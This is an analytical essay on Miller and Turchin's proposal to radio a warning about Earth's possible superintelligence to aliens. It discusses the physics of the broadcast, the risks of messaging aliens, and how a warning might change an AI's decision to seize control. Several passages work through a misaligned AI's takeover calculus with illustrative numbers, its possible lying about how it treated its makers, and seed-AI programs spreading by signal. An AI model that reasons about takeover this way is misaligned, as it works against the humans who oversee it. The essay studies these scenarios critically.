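Yudkowsky's argument also depends on predicting motives, but it applies only to aliens we can see. It gives no reason to doubt that aliens are here and hiding perfectly. Vinding thinks that possibility could deserve a starting probability of 1 to 10% or more. Miller could adopt this view, since his argument requires aliens to be watching us but doesn't require Navy pilots to have seen them, and aliens who hide perfectly are more likely to be able to stop a superintelligence. But the sightings would then be no evidence for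 them, so he would need to justify the whole 10% on other grounds.

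## The proposal to warn aliens about AI from Earth

Aliens who are too far away to watch us can't stop a lethal AI on Earth, but the AI might eventually reach them. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 12 November 2025, Miller and Turchin argued that we should warn these aliens by radio while humans still control the transmitters.

Recipients would learn that Earth may soon build a superintelligence and that later signals from Earth could come from it. They should not run, compile or build anything based on a signal from Earth until they have somehow verified that no malicious AI controls the planet.

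METI, short for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, is the deliberate sending of signals to aliens. Miller was already fairly relaxed about it at his 2020 lecture. According to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future*, he thought that enforcing a moratorium on METI was probably impossible. The blogger replied that Miller's month of loud broadcasting wasn't worth the risk, because any harm might fall on our distant descendants. Miller and Turchin think the warning in their 2025 proposal could help us even if nobody ever answers.

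### Why an AI might spread by radio

Miller and Turchin expect an unaligned AI to expand as fast as it can, and signals travel faster than ships. Turchin had worked out the method in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, where aliens are the attackers and we are the victims. (SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly means listening for signals.)

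In his scenario, a bright beacon draws astronomers' attention to a weaker signal that carries much more information. The signal begins with pictures, encoded line by line as in early television. The sender shows photographs of transistors and resistors beside symbols for them, then uses those symbols to describe the design of a simple computer. The final part is a program for that computer, a "seed AI" that can improve itself without changing its goals. The sender adds bait, such as cures for every disease or power over rival recipients. Once the program controls the planet, it builds transmitters and sends the same message onward.

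Turchin thinks that if tens of thousands of people had such a message, someone would run it out of curiosity. Governments might also race to run it for fear that a rival would do so first.

The attack works only if a dangerous AI is small enough to send. Turchin cites an estimate that a human mind holds about a gigabyte of information, which would take about two and a half years to transmit at 100 bits per second. The receiving civilization must also have radio telescopes but no powerful AI of its own, a stage he thinks may last only a few decades. And ships must be much slower than light, or the AI gains little by sending signals ahead of them.

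The warning would also tell aliens to refuse AI sent from Earth with good intentions. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* describes a proposal to send them an AI model.

### Aiming at Andromeda

Miller and Turchin would send the warning with existing equipment, such as the Deep Space Network, which NASA uses to talk to spacecraft. They first suggest aiming at nearby stars with habitable planets, but then argue for starting much farther away, because nearby aliens probably know about us already and distant ones would have longer to prepare. They suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about halfway between its core and its edge.

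A defender of the proposal gave an example in the comments on the LessWrong post. Suppose an AI takes over Earth next year, and a civilization in Andromeda would have run its program if we hadn't sent a warning. The AI must now send a ship. If v is the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, then

time to prepare = distance × (1/v − 1)

Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so a ship at 90% of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the warning.

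| Speed of the ship | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years |

Another commenter noted that 280,000 years is only about one round trip across Andromeda at light speed, which leaves a galaxy-wide civilization little time to coordinate. The defender answered that many places would receive the warning at nearly the same time and could each prepare locally. Even 2,500 years is a long time for an already advanced civilization. But the civilization would also have to believe the warning, which would arrive only slightly earlier than the AI's first signal.

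### Whether anyone could hear and understand it

Several commenters doubted that the signal would get through. The user jbash asked how much energy a broadcast in all directions would need. Another asked what $50 million would buy, and whether listeners in Andromeda would need an antenna the size of a solar system. Defenders replied, without giving a calculation, that the sender could focus the beam and that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers, perhaps as large as a Dyson sphere.

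A rough one is possible with some assumptions that are not Miller and Turchin's. The receiving area needed is

area = 10 × k × T × R × 4πd² ÷ P

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the receiver's noise temperature, R the number of bits per second and d the distance. P is the power of a transmitter that would look equally bright if it radiated in all directions. The factor of 10 makes the energy in each bit ten times the noise. The figures below assume a P of 20 trillion watts, roughly that of the radar at the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, with T at 20 kelvin and R at one bit per second.

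| Target | Width of dish needed |
|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri (4.2 light years) | 2 meters |
| A star 1,000 light years away | 450 meters |
| Andromeda | 1,100 kilometers |

At that rate, a message of 100,000 bits takes a little over a day. So energy isn't an insurmountable problem, and a receiver in Andromeda could be far smaller than a solar system. A bigger problem is that the aliens might not be looking. A single dish 1,100 kilometers wide would see a patch of sky only about 0.3 light years across at our distance, so the aliens would have to point it at the Sun just as the message arrived, unless they were watching a huge number of directions at once.

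The aliens would also have to understand the message. Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for any civilization with physics and computers. A commenter asked whether anyone had tested it on physicists who had never seen it. A defender knew of no test but said that hackers had broken much harder codes. The commenter replied that codebreakers know the hidden message will make sense to them. An English speaker who had never heard of Chinese writing might find a plain Chinese text harder to read than an encrypted English one.

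CosmicOS also conflicts with the warning, which is that aliens should never run programs from Earth. Turchin's earlier paper quotes a description of CosmicOS as a message that recipients understand mainly by "treating it as a computer program and executing it," so aliens would have to run a program from Earth to read the warning. Pictures would avoid this problem.

### Changing our own AI's decision

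On the EA Forum, one defender of the proposal said its main goal was to improve our negotiating position with our own superintelligence, which might at first be very uncertain about aliens. The defender compared the warning to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is in the room and about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether the police are outside.

Miller and Turchin reason that an AI will take more risks to seize control if success would let it expand faster. If aliens have been warned and refuse its signals, a takeover is worth less to the AI.

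These numbers, which are not theirs, illustrate how this could work. A failed takeover is worth 0 to the AI, cooperating with humans 40 and a successful takeover 100. The AI should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. If the warning reduces the value of success to 80, the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%.

This changes the decision only for an AI whose chance of success is between 40% and 50%. An AI that is sure to succeed still prefers 80 to 40. An AI that wants only Earth's resources doesn't care what happens in Andromeda, so success is still worth 100 to it.

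A drop from 100 to 80 is also a generous assumption. If the AI sees only a 1% chance that the warning will slow it by that much, the value falls to 99.8 and the threshold rises only to 40.1%. The warning might hurt a peaceful AI too. Miller and Turchin admit that if we solve alignment, aliens may still distrust every signal from Earth. If that reduces the value of cooperation from 40 to 32, the threshold returns to 40%. So the warning deters a takeover only if it reduces the value of success by a larger proportion than the value of cooperation. One commenter thought it might even make the AI hurry, which is plausible if the AI has already decided to expand and doesn't want to give the aliens time to arm.

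The message could also propose a rule that aliens should treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well, and that we will do the same for any AI they create. This requires much less of the AI, because it could take over and still leave us alone. If it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting aliens who follow the rule and could take away a tenth of what it values, its expected loss from killing us is 0.01% of what it values. An AI that expects to control many stars would give up far less than that by sparing one planet.

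But the aliens would need to know how the AI had treated us, and it could lie about that. Our side of the bargain is also weak, because humans can't promise anything about how Earth will treat alien AIs once the AI has taken over. Aliens might also adopt such a rule without hearing from us, and a clever AI would already have considered that.

Miller has also tried to influence future AIs more directly, by writing a letter with Olle Häggström and others that asks advanced AIs to be nice to life on Earth. Chakrabarti (2025) updated this letter in *Epistle to the Successor*. Miller and Turchin similarly expect the warning to become part of an AI's training data. Publishing the warning is enough for that, but actually transmitting it adds to its effect on the AI if the AI thinks somebody might receive it.

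### Watching aliens and distant ones

The warning might also lead any aliens already watching us to treat us better. Miller's 2023 calculation uses a 5% chance that nearby aliens exist and would intervene. If the warning made them 60% rather than 50% likely to spare us, the chance of a peaceful intervention would rise by half a percentage point.

A commenter on the EA Forum asked why such aliens wouldn't already know what was going on. A defender of the proposal replied that the aliens don't yet know how reckless we will be. That is true, but aliens watching closely enough to judge us could presumably read the post without a broadcast. They might conclude that some humans care about other civilizations, or that we know how dangerous our AI is and are building it anyway.

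The moral argument for a warning doesn't depend on any benefit to us. Miller and Turchin wrote that releasing an expanding AI could be a catastrophe "trillions of times worse" than anything humans have done, because we would be risking every living world in our region of the universe. Turchin and Denkenberger had already listed humanity as a possible threat to alien life that has yet to arise, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2018).

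Miller and Turchin consider a universe where life is common but superintelligence is rare. If superintelligence is rare because few living worlds produce a technological species, few aliens will have radio receivers. If technological species are common but hardly ever build superintelligence, we probably won't build it either, for the reasons in Miller's earlier work on the great filter. The duty to warn is strongest if there are many listeners and we are unusually reckless. The duty not to build the AI doesn't depend on anyone listening, and Miller and Turchin agree that preventing the AI would do far more good than warning about it.

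A LessWrong commenter made a related objection. Aliens at our level would benefit from a warning only during the couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying themselves or becoming wiser. For example, suppose a beam covers five million stars, and every one of them produces a radio civilization once in five billion years. If each is vulnerable for 200 years, the expected number of vulnerable civilizations when the message arrives is

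5 million × 200 ÷ 5 billion = 0.2

If only one star in a thousand ever produces such a civilization, the number falls to 0.0002.

One defender accepted that any one message was extremely unlikely to succeed, but argued that sending many could still be justified because the cost was tiny and the benefit enormous. The same reasoning applies to tiny chances of enormous harm, so it supports the proposal only if the messages are more likely to help than to harm. Another defender pointed out that the rule about rewarding considerate AIs could be useful to civilizations of any age.

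Older civilizations might need the warning too, if they had all decided that superintelligence was too dangerous to build and assumed everyone else would decide the same. A critic on the EA Forum asked whether perhaps millions of civilizations could all have done this. That is hard to believe, and Miller used similar reasoning in 2016 when he doubted that AI was the Great Filter.

### Silence and listening

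The dark forest is the idea that civilizations stay silent because any that reveals itself may be attacked. Miller and Turchin propose a "reverse dark forest," in which civilizations stay mostly silent so that a misaligned AI can't tell whether it is alone.

Silence would preserve the AI's uncertainty without adding to it. Suppose an AI starts with a 10% chance that a powerful civilization is nearby. If 90% of such civilizations would be visible, an empty sky reduces that chance to about 1%. If all of them hide, it stays at 10%. An AI that started at one in a million would hardly be deterred either way. The norm of silence also requires civilizations to cooperate without communicating, and the warning is itself an exception to it.

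Miller and Turchin would normally avoid alien signals, but they make an exception if we expect to build a paperclip maximizer ourselves. They credit Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the argument that if we are doomed anyway, a malicious alien AI can't make things much worse, while an aligned one might save us. Turchin's earlier paper gives an example in which we have a 1% chance of survival and an alien program has a 50% chance of saving us, so running it makes us 50 times as likely to survive.

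The 50% is hard to reconcile with the rest of Turchin's paper, which estimates that an infected civilization would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one, because its main goal is to copy itself. If one civilization in ten million is infected, half of all signals are malicious. If ten in ten million are, a random signal has only about a 9% chance of being safe, slightly below the bottom of Miller's 10 to 40% range for our chance of surviving ASI. On those figures, we should risk our own AI rather than the signal.

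The argument also undermines the warning, because aliens who expect their own AI to kill them could reason the same way and run the program they receive from Earth anyway.

### The danger of sending it

A common objection to METI is that it could attract an attack. Miller and Turchin reply that anyone able to harm us almost certainly already knows that Earth has life, because its atmosphere has shown chemical signs of it for hundreds of millions of years. BBC Science Focus' *Should we be signalling our existence to alien life?* makes the same argument. Turchin and Denkenberger add that those signs have never provoked an attack, and they call the risk from METI "minuscule."

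However, aliens who tolerate life may not tolerate superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger note that signs of our technology have reached only about a hundred light years into space. Aliens farther away would learn from the warning that we have technology and that we may be about to build something dangerous to them.

Miller and Turchin also reply that aliens more than a hundred light years away could not hear the warning and strike back in less than two centuries, by which time we will almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend us. One defender argued that METI is risky if dangerous AI is impossible and aliens are near but slow, but that AI is the main risk if superintelligence is coming soon and aliens are far away. This is reasonable, but someone who is unsure about AI has to take both dangers into account.

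The warning might also give aliens the idea of building AI. A commenter imagined this happening to a civilization that had never thought of making an artificial mind, and joked that people were too busy wondering whether China or America would win the race "to see Sirius sneaking up on us."

Miller and Turchin hope that a broadcast would make the danger of AI more concrete to other humans. They admit that most people would find it strange, which could damage the credibility of the AI safety movement. One commenter wanted polls of the public, astronomers, congressional staff and NASA employees before any broadcast. A defender of the proposal replied that reaching agreement would take many years of debate, so someone could send the warning unilaterally, perhaps from a private transmitter.

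A secret or rushed broadcast would be a bad way to win people over. The physicist James Benford argued in *Comments on METI* (2013) that whether to signal is ultimately a social question that should be widely discussed. *SETI vs METI Dispute* (Cowing, 2017) quotes the SETI researcher Dan Werthimer's estimate that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers consider METI potentially dangerous. Even if that figure is too high, such a broadcast would anger many of the scientists whose support would make the warning look less strange.
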